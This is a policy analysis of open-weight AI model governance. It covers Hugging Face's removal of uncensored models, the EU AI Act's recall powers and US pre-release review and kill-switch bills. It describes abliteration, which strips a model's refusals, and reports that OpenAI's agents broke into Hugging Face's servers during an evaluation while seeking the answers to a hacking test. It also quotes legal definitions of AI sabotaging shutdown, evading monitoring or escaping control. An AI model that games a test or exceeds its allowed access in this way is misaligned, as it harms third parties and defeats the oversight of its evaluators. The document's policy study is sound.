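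Hugging Face also lets users flag content that breaks the rules and has a "Not For All Audiences" tag that warns of violence or sex, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, adds that the security firm Protect AI scans models on the site for malicious code. These scans protect people who download a model against viruses hidden in its files, but they do not test whether the model could write a virus for use against someone else.

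### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting a repository does not affect copies that have already been downloaded. Some companies may have copies they never planned to keep, because they fetch models through an internal store, such as JFrog's Artifactory, that keeps a copy of each one. Under the terms of service, anyone who makes a repository public also gives other users an irrevocable licence to reproduce and adapt its contents through Hugging Face's services. If the uploader later closes the account, Hugging Face does not delete other users' copies.

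Many of the copies are modified versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models without safeguards, found that other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, in compressed formats suited to different software. The number varies widely. The account huihui-ai had posted 192 originals, from which others had made roughly 1,800 compressed versions, an average of more than nine each. These copies are under other accounts and partly on other sites, mainly Ollama, so deleting the original removes only one source. Application developers tend to use the compressed versions, so many users might not notice that the original was gone.

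Hugging Face could also delete the copies on its own site, as GitHub did after Meta's copyright notice. Uploaders often name the model they started from, which makes many derived versions easy to find, but an uploader who expects a deletion can leave the name out. Hugging Face also cannot remove copies hosted on Ollama.

Announcing a deletion in advance gives people time to save the files. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, said it would ban models of real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, so companies that neither made nor hosted the models had some control over their removal. Uploaders had a short period before the removal, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save the models. 404 Media later found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

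Nobody seems to have measured how much a takedown reduces a model's use, or how long deleted models typically survive elsewhere. A good study would track downloads of a model and all its copies before and after the deletion, and compare them with downloads of similar models that stayed up. This would be difficult because each site keeps its own count and private copying leaves no record.

Judging by download counts, Hugging Face could interrupt a large share of downloads of uncensored models by deleting a few popular ones, at least until people found copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the criminal use of language models, identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the platform. They had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The most popular had 20 million and the tenth had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for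 at least 43 million, almost a quarter of the total. But the most popular was Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that Mistral AI had itself published without safety training. Deleting it would have inconvenienced many people with no interest in crime.

### One removal among thousands

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation published in Transformer on 11 November 2026, reported that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". All three tags mean that someone has removed a model's safeguards. Abliteration does this by editing the weights to suppress the internal activity behind refusals. Heretic is a program that automates abliteration.

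The figure is roughly 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face, if the site had about 3 million. It probably includes many old or weak models that would be little use to an attacker, and it misses models whose uploaders did not use the tags. It also doesn't mean that the number has fallen since the 2025 study found 11,598, because that study did not rely on tags alone and counted models that had never had safeguards.

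In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled as being for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, reports that the uploader, Audnai, still had other models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. An account called dealignai claimed to have successfully tested its own version on writing ransomware, password-guessing tools and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

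These claims are advertisements, but there is some independent evidence that the model could be dangerous. 何 cites tests in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in the test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible for a model of this strength. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, but about two months after it came out, others were offering versions without its safeguards.

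Hugging Face's written policy appears to forbid at least some of these models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", and clear violations are subject to immediate action. Hugging Face can reasonably argue that the policy allows a general-purpose model that never refuses, because such a model is not necessarily designed for hacking. Keeping a model whose uploader advertises that it writes ransomware is much harder to defend.

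何 gives no explanation from Hugging Face for removing one model and leaving the others. The company may have acted on a complaint about that model alone, since it can't realistically inspect millions of repositories by hand. Or it may pay most attention to what the uploader says the model is for. In that case, an uploader could keep a model on the site by rewriting its description. Novices might then have more trouble finding it, but the weights would be just as dangerous.

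The company's decisions have been inconsistent before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that it deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder personally removed one of the Xi models, objecting to its "political purposes". A platform with this much discretion can act quickly, but outsiders can hardly predict what it will remove.

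People who work on these models disagree about whether the platform should host them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an interest in saying so, and nobody has counted the users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals look for weaknesses, but he sees clear risks in giving them away and thinks Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants people to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

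As a compromise, Hugging Face could require manual approval for downloads of the most capable models without safeguards. Researchers could still get them, but someone would have looked at each applicant first. Copies would probably leak, but casual misuse would take more effort. Hugging Face would have to check the applicants itself or choose someone else to do it, because an uploader who advertises a model for hacking is unlikely to turn many people away.

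### What Nvidia is buying

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that about $1 billion of this is for retaining employees, and that the companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, so the price is about 86 times revenue. Fortune (2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying more for Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI than for its present business.

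Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and support models from every developer. It also promised that users could still choose their own chips and cloud providers, and would not need Nvidia hardware. These promises matter to Nvidia's competitors, but they don't settle which models Hugging Face will delete or who will decide. They also aren't part of the contract with users. Under its terms of service, Hugging Face can change the rules ten days after posting the new version, and anyone who keeps using the site accepts the changes.

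Removals from the platform will probably depend on Nvidia's interests as well as the written policy. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and says it contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, so it has good reason to keep the site's collection large. But it also needs the US government's permission to sell its advanced chips in some countries, including China, which makes it more exposed to official pressure than Hugging Face was on its own. According to The Energy Mag, Nvidia warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could harm the business.

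A government that wanted a Chinese model off American sites could press Nvidia informally, as officials pressed Anthropic before issuing the order on Fable 5, or extend export controls to companies that distribute weights. Either would give the state some control over the supply of a model whose developer it cannot command, but none over platforms abroad. Hugging Face is banned in China, as 404 Media notes, so Chinese developers already need other sites to reach users at home.

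### The July break-in and GLM-5.2

In the same year, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to defend itself. In July, AI agents broke into its systems by uploading a dataset that ran commands on one of its servers. They collected passwords and other credentials, then moved through several internal networks over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the break-in had happened while it was evaluating its own models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were looking for the answers to a hacking test.

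Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the attack. It wanted AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading hosted models, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had added its stricter classifier to Fable only about two weeks earlier, which may have contributed to the blocking.

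Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The work took hours instead of the usual days. The company also avoided sending the attacker's data, which referred to stolen credentials, to an outside provider. It advises other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can restrict. A safeguard based only on the text of a request may not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because both may send the same code. During a break-in, a defender has no time to argue with the supplier. A supplier could also withdraw a hosted model for reasons unrelated to the defender, as Anthropic had to do in June.

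But providers could solve part of the problem without publishing weights. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, says that no leading provider lets verified incident responders get past its safeguards. Until one does, she recommends a self-hosted model as a backup, but not as a substitute for the providers' safeguards. Anthropic already gives approved organisations a less restricted model, Mythos 5, so a similar arrangement for investigators seems feasible. That arrangement would not help a company that can't let the data leave its own systems.

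One incident also cannot show how often hosted models block defenders, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models quickly, which a small company might not. It also has a commercial interest in open models, although it gave a measured account and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident does not justify hosting the models in Transformer's investigation either, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, not a version whose safeguards someone else had removed.

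## The EU AI Act: a power to recall models that may not be recallable

The European Union's 2024 AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. A developer that hosts its model can comply by switching it off for European users. If the developer has published the weights, it can delete its download page, but the Act does not explain how it could recall the copies that other people hold.

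### What the Commission can ask for

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act calls the company that develops and supplies it the provider. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, pages of an official online edition of the Act, set out what the Commission can demand from providers:

- documents and information about the model;
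- access to the model, so that the Commission or independent experts can evaluate it;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- limits on the model's supply, or its withdrawal or recall.

A systemic risk is a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures against such a risk, but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The text therefore appears to let the Commission request the most drastic measure on weaker grounds than a mild one, though it would probably struggle to defend doing so in court.

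Although Article 93 calls these demands requests, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

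The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. A provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, which would be far too long to stop people from copying a model. But the Commission can impose urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

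This process is closer to what Anthropic wanted in June than the letter it received from the US Commerce Department. The Commission must give reasons when it requests access to a model, and a provider facing a fine can see the documents behind the findings. The Commission's powers cover only the EU market, so Anthropic could have obeyed a similar European request without cutting off customers in the United States or Japan.

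### What "recall" means in the Act

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which people can use, and not for the models inside them that produce the answers. The weights of gpt-oss are a model, and a customer service program built on them is a system. Article 93 lets the Commission ask for the recall of a model, but neither that article nor the Act's definitions explain what recalling a model involves.

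The definitions for systems are still the best available guide. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy of the amended text, withdrawal means any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Once deployers have the system, recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

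The word "aiming" could matter a great deal to an open-weight developer. If the same meaning applies to models, a serious attempt to end the use of existing copies could count as a recall, even if many people kept theirs. The rule on fines supports this reading, because a developer that has done everything possible has hardly been negligent. The Commission could reply that the developer made a recall impossible by publishing the weights and should not benefit from that. But this is an objection to the decision to release the model, and the Commission would do better to raise it beforehand.

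### The powers applied to published weights

The Commission can still request information after an open release, because it needs the provider's records, not copies of the model. The provider can hand over its test results and a description of the training, but not a list of everyone who has the model, because it doesn't have one.

Open weights make evaluation easier because the Commission can download them like anyone else, run them on its own machines and fine-tune them to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For a hosted model, it needs the provider's help, but the implementing regulation allows it to demand the weights and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. METR did not have such access when it reviewed gpt-oss, and neither did the British and American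 testers of Kimi K3.

Measures to reduce a risk are much less effective after release, because people who have the old weights can ignore a correction. Honest businesses may well install one if the provider explains the fault. The provider could also offer a small, easy-to-install add-on, as the developers of Apertus do to remove personal data.

A provider can withdraw an open-weight model, but only partly. It can delete its download page, stop selling access and ask platforms to remove copies. Since the power concerns the EU market, the provider might instead comply by blocking only European visitors from the page. Europeans could still get the model by using a virtual private network or finding a copy that someone else had posted.

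In a recall, the provider could publish a warning and ask the business customers it knows to delete the model. It could contact more people if it had required users to register before downloading, as Hugging Face's gating allows. A developer that takes the possibility of a recall seriously should probably require registration from the start, although this would not help it reach people who got the file from someone else.

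### The period before publication

The Commission's powers would be most useful while the provider has the only copies, but it is unclear how far they apply then. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, this means Article 93 would not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. Yet the implementing regulation expressly mentions preventing a model from being made available, which suggests the Commission expects to be able to act before release.

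The Commission should at least know that such a model is coming. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official answer the European Commission wrote shortly before August, explains that a provider must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If a company had plainly skipped this work and was about to publish the weights, the Commission would have a good case for an interim measure.

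It would be harder to stop a company that had done the work and wrongly decided that the model was safe enough. The Commission might find no breach of the Act on which to base an interim measure, and would then have to rely on Article 93. A staged release would help. If a company first offers its model to Europeans only as a hosted service, much as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days, the model is already on the market. The Commission can then evaluate it and ask the company to "restrict the making available" of the model by keeping it hosted. Eleven days is very little time for that, particularly because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must consult a board of national representatives before it starts an evaluation.

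### What open-source developers escape

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Only the last two of these duties apply to open-source providers.

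To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must also let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Apache 2.0, the licence of gpt-oss, should meet this condition. Kimi K3's licence is less likely to, because it requires large companies that sell access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

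According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. *Article 54* exempts open-source providers from this duty as well.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. This makes sense, because open publication can replace some documentation but does not make a model less dangerous. A company that downloads a small translation model can inspect it and learn much of what the missing documents would have contained. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, publishing its weights gives that help to more people and prevents the provider from monitoring them. The authorities need the provider's test results for such a model at least as much as for a hosted one.

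The rules also leave a gap for people who modify a model. A company that changes one substantially takes on a provider's duties. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a consultancy's summary, gives the Commission's threshold as more than a third of the computing used for the original model, with an adjustment if that model had systemic risk. This sensibly spares a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents from a developer's duties. But removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so someone who posts such an "abliterated" version on Hugging Face will usually be far below a threshold of this kind, even though the change may matter more for safety than a much larger amount of ordinary training.

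### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives providers a more detailed way to meet them. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed it. According to *Beyond the Binary*, also published in July 2025, the Code advises providers of both open and hosted models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, the Code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warning the companies that will build on the model.

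This is the right emphasis, but the measures differ in how well they last. A warning helps a software company that wants to use the model safely, but it does not stop an attacker. Safeguards trained into the model may not survive fine-tuning, so a developer could follow this advice and still publish a model that others can easily make dangerous.

Neither the duties in Article 53 nor the Commission's powers in Articles 91 to 93 require anyone outside the company to approve an open release. The Code could not make approval compulsory for every provider either, because it is voluntary and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The provider does its own assessment and decides whether to publish, and the Commission can step in if it objects. The Act does require an outside body to assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical products, before they go on sale.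 An open-weight general-purpose model can therefore reach the public with less outside checking than a narrower product, even though anyone can download it and it cannot then be recalled. Proposals for tiered release would tie openness more closely to evidence of safety.

### A request to a developer in Singapore

Suppose a company in Singapore with a turnover of €200 million publishes a model with systemic risk on its own website and on Hugging Face. Two months later, independent experts who advise the Commission warn it that the model can help people attack power stations. The AI Office downloads the weights, confirms the danger and talks to the company. The Commission then asks the company to withdraw and recall the model.

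The company has a representative in the EU because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can deal with this representative instead of the company. If the company refuses to cooperate, the representative must give up the role and tell the AI Office why, so the Commission could lose its contact in Europe when it needs one.

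If the company cooperates, it deletes its download pages, closes its service to European customers and asks the businesses it knows to stop using the model. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. Here the limit is €15 million, because 3% of turnover is €6 million. The fine may be difficult to collect if the company has no property in Europe. The company may still pay so that it can keep its European customers, but a developer that earns nothing there has much less reason to.

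Hugging Face did not develop the model, so it is not the provider, and the Commission cannot use Article 93 to make it delete the files. The Act also covers distributors of AI systems, but a folder of weights is not clearly a system. EU law on online platforms may offer another way to require removal. In practice, Hugging Face would probably remove the model if the Commission asked, since its terms allow it to remove almost anything.

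Meanwhile, a student in Lyon has posted a second copy. The student did not develop the model either, and is not "making it available" under the Act's definition, because the student is not supplying it as part of a business. The people who reposted WizardLM 2 after Microsoft deleted it were probably in a similar position. Hugging Face could also remove the student's copy, but would have to find it first.

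A German engineering firm has been running the model on its own servers to write software. Article 93 does not apply to the firm, because it only uses the model. If it had built a product on the model, it would be the provider of an AI system. National authorities would usually supervise the firm in either case. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the AI Office supervises systems mainly when one company or group developed both the system and the model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform.

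A national authority can have an AI system withdrawn or recalled, but only if it has grounds to act against that particular system. The danger in the Singaporean model might not be enough if the German firm uses the model only to write code for its own machines. Authorities across the EU might also have to deal with thousands of firms, and nobody has a list of them. Many firms would voluntarily stop using the model once they heard about the danger, for fear of liability. A firm that had spent a year building a product on it might wait for a formal order.

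The last copy is on the laptop of someone in Warsaw who uses the model to practise English. The Act does not treat this person as a deployer, so its definition of recall does not cover the copy, even if that definition extends to models. If the laptop's owner used the model to attack a power station, the police could investigate under criminal law, but the recall would already have failed.

### Official guidance on open releases

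The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025) that providers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility because so many other systems depend on their models. The July 2026 amendments did not change the Commission's powers to evaluate and recall these models.

From 2 December 2026, the amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. If people get around the safeguards, the provider should correct the problem. Under a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law, the corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, such as through an open-source release. For providers that keep "effective control" through a platform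 or website, the recital suggests monitoring and reporting misuse.

Lawmakers thus seem to accept that an open developer can do less after release. If the Commission took the same approach to Article 93, it would ask for a reasonable effort to recall a model and would not punish the developer for copies it could not reach. That would be fair to the developer, but a company could then reduce its later duties by giving up control. The ban partly avoids this by also requiring adequate safeguards from the start. These must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't involve significant technical changes. A filter as easy to disable as Stable Diffusion's would probably not be enough.

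The Commission wrote before August that it would begin enforcement by holding technical discussions with providers, and might use its formal powers if those were not enough. It expected these discussions to continue much as before, or to intensify. None of these official texts mentions a case in which the Commission has asked for the recall of an open-weight model, or explains what it would accept as a successful recall.

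## United States proposals for government review before release

The European Commission can ask for a recall, but developers do not need its approval to publish weights. American politicians debated for much of 2026 whether models should need their government's approval, or at least have to undergo its tests, before release. President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in June, and members of Congress proposed compulsory reviews and powers to block releases or shut models down. None of the bills had become law by early December. Several sponsors seem to have had hosted models in mind, so it is often unclear how a bill would affect a developer that publishes weights.

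### The NTIA report and California's SB 1047

In a July 2024 report commissioned by President Biden, NTIA advised against immediate restrictions on open weights. It recommended that the government instead monitor the most capable open models by collecting evidence about risks and comparing it with thresholds, and restrict access only if the evidence justified it.

NTIA set a high bar for that evidence because it looked only at marginal risk. A danger counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the danger from older technology, such as search engines, or from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. It also had to come from future releases and go beyond what people could already do with published models. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe open models did not make it wise to release another that was equally unsafe.

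The weakness of this approach is timing, as NTIA recognised. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and their results are little help in predicting how much danger the next model will add. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore appear only after the release, when a restriction is least effective. To get the evidence in time, a government has to test the model before the developer publishes it, and most of the 2026 proposals try to arrange this.

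California's legislature passed SB 1047 a month after NTIA's report. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of such a model. Critics feared that this would make open release illegal, since no developer can shut down other people's copies. Their fear had some basis in an early version of the bill, which defined a full shutdown to include all copies of the model and all models derived from it.

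The final version of the bill defined a full shutdown more narrowly, as stopping the model's training and stopping any copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. Meta could have published the weights of a large Llama model and still met the shutdown requirement, as long as it could switch off its own copies. The legislature removed this obstacle to open release by accepting that nobody would be able to shut down the other copies.

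SB 1047's main control over open release applied before a model was released. Under the bill, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version derived from it, would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Derived versions included copies whose safeguards had been cheaply removed by fine-tuning, so the developer had to consider such changes in advance. The developer made this judgement itself. California's attorney general could sue over a violation but did not have to approve the release.

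Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. His criticism applies to any cost threshold, especially for open-weight models, because people can cheaply fine-tune a mid-sized one for a dangerous task. Members of Congress have continued to use such thresholds.

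### Four federal measures from 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that three senators were negotiating a broader bill. On 10 November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

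| Measure | Models covered | Who reviews, and who can refuse | Time limit | If the government is late | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (June) | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold; nobody can refuse a release | Government access for up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | The developer can go ahead | Not mentioned |
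| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if a company hosts them and earns at least $500 million a year from them | No review before release; the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident | Five days to decide a company's request for reconsideration | The request fails | Only a factor when officials update the definitions |
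| Senate draft (September) | The most advanced models | Negotiators disagree about who should test; the government could block a release | None reported | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| American AI Security Act (November) | The most powerful models, under Commerce Department regulations | The NSA; developers must generally carry out its recommendations before deployment | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | The developer can deploy the model | No rule reported |

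### Powers to act before release

Under Trump's order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

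The order's review covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this focus as part of a wider shift from the concern with AI safety in Biden's rescinded order towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

The scheme would suit a staged release like that of GLM-5.3. It suits an immediate open release less well, because the 30 days end when partners get the model, and a developer that releases its model openly at once may have no partners. The developer could still volunteer its model for testing, but it would have to agree on a timetable with the government.

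The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, but it does not limit the government's other legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of these powers, export law, against Claude Fable 5. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme would reasonably consider this.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the scheme's review periods and trusted partners. This seems likely for American companies that sell hosted models, since they want government contracts and to avoid a repeat of what happened in June. The pressure would be much weaker on a small developer that posts its weights and sells nothing, or on a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

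The American AI Security Act would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* says the NSA would get "full access". If that included the weights, the agency could do its own malicious fine-tuning.

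Gottheimer said in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter because some evidence about what foreign attackers can do is classified. The government may also lack capacity, and the bill allows for this by letting the developer deploy its model if the review isn't finished on time.

That default would protect companies if the agency never answered. A late review of a hosted model does limited harm, but if the agency missed the deadline for an open-weight model, the government would permanently lose its chance to stop the release. Sixty days should usually be enough for basic tests. But if several companies submitted large models at once, the agency should start with any whose weights the developer planned to publish.

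The bill would also require a review before a company deployed a model it had substantially modified. This rule is hard to apply to open weights. If removing safeguards counts as a substantial modification, everyone who posts an "abliterated" model on Hugging Face might need an NSA review, and many of these people are anonymous or abroad. If it doesn't count, one of the most dangerous changes anyone can make to a model would not be reviewed. It would probably be better for the first review to cover what others could easily turn the model into.

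A U.S. Senate bill (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published in July, defines the models it covers as those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and those that someone "could" modify to do so. Under this definition, a developer could not avoid testing by pointing out that its model refused dangerous requests as released. But the definition is very broad, since someone with enough money and data could modify many ordinary models to do dangerous things. A workable law would need to specify how much effort to assume someone would put into modifying a model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

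An earlier U.S. Senate bill, introduced in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems crossed a computing threshold would have to take part. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has taken part and handed over the required information. Read literally, the bill would allow a developer that had done both to release a model that did badly in the tests.

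The Senate draft from September goes further and would let the government block the release of a model it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Stan, the negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

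Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models would be advanced enough to qualify. A law covering only the most advanced models could leave out open-weight models a few months behind. Leaving them out would be a mistake, for the reasons Tse and colleagues give for setting stricter thresholds for open weights.

### A power to shut models down afterwards

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only after deployment. It would cover a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off all users or suspend particular ones. Officials would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version.

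A developer loses these powers over downloaded copies when it publishes weights, and the bill does not try to restore them. The bill would not normally cover a company that only posted a file for download. Lieu's argument for the bill was about hosted models. He says in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the law is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies without permission.

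The bill could still affect how people use open models, because it applies to whoever operates a system, regardless of who developed it. Suppose a cloud company earns $600 million a year by selling access to an open-weight model that cost enough to train to fall under the bill. The company would have to be able to shut down its service, even if the developer were in Beijing. If it did shut the service down, its customers could move to a host that was exempt because it earned less than $500 million, or run the model themselves.

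Each year the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of which companies and systems the law covers. It would have to consider, among other things, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", and it might use that factor to include developers of open-weight models. But a regulation requiring those developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models would amount to a ban on open release, and if Congress wants such a ban, it should make that decision openly.

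The department could order a shutdown only if it determined that a "covered incident" had already happened. The bill's definition includes an AI system that:

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- hides its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- escapes control, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

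*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to stop any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill's text. Under that text, a warning that a system could cause harm would not be enough. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order against Fable 5, because the government was worried about a jailbreak that researchers had found in testing.

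The bill also might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that Lieu used to argue for it. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time. The government could argue that the agents had left the test when they broke into another company's servers. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened, which may be why the bill does not settle the point.

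A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and tell users where possible. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it could not switch the system back on while it waited. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day.

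Here a lack of response from the government counts against the company, whereas under the American AI Security Act it counts in the company's favour. The difference is defensible for hosted models because a company can restart a system after a mistaken shutdown, although it may lose a lot of money and some customers in the meantime.

### Chinese models already in American products

American lawmakers have mostly proposed restricting the use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, another of Gottheimer's bills, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report with similar ideas. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, summarises its 12 recommendations.

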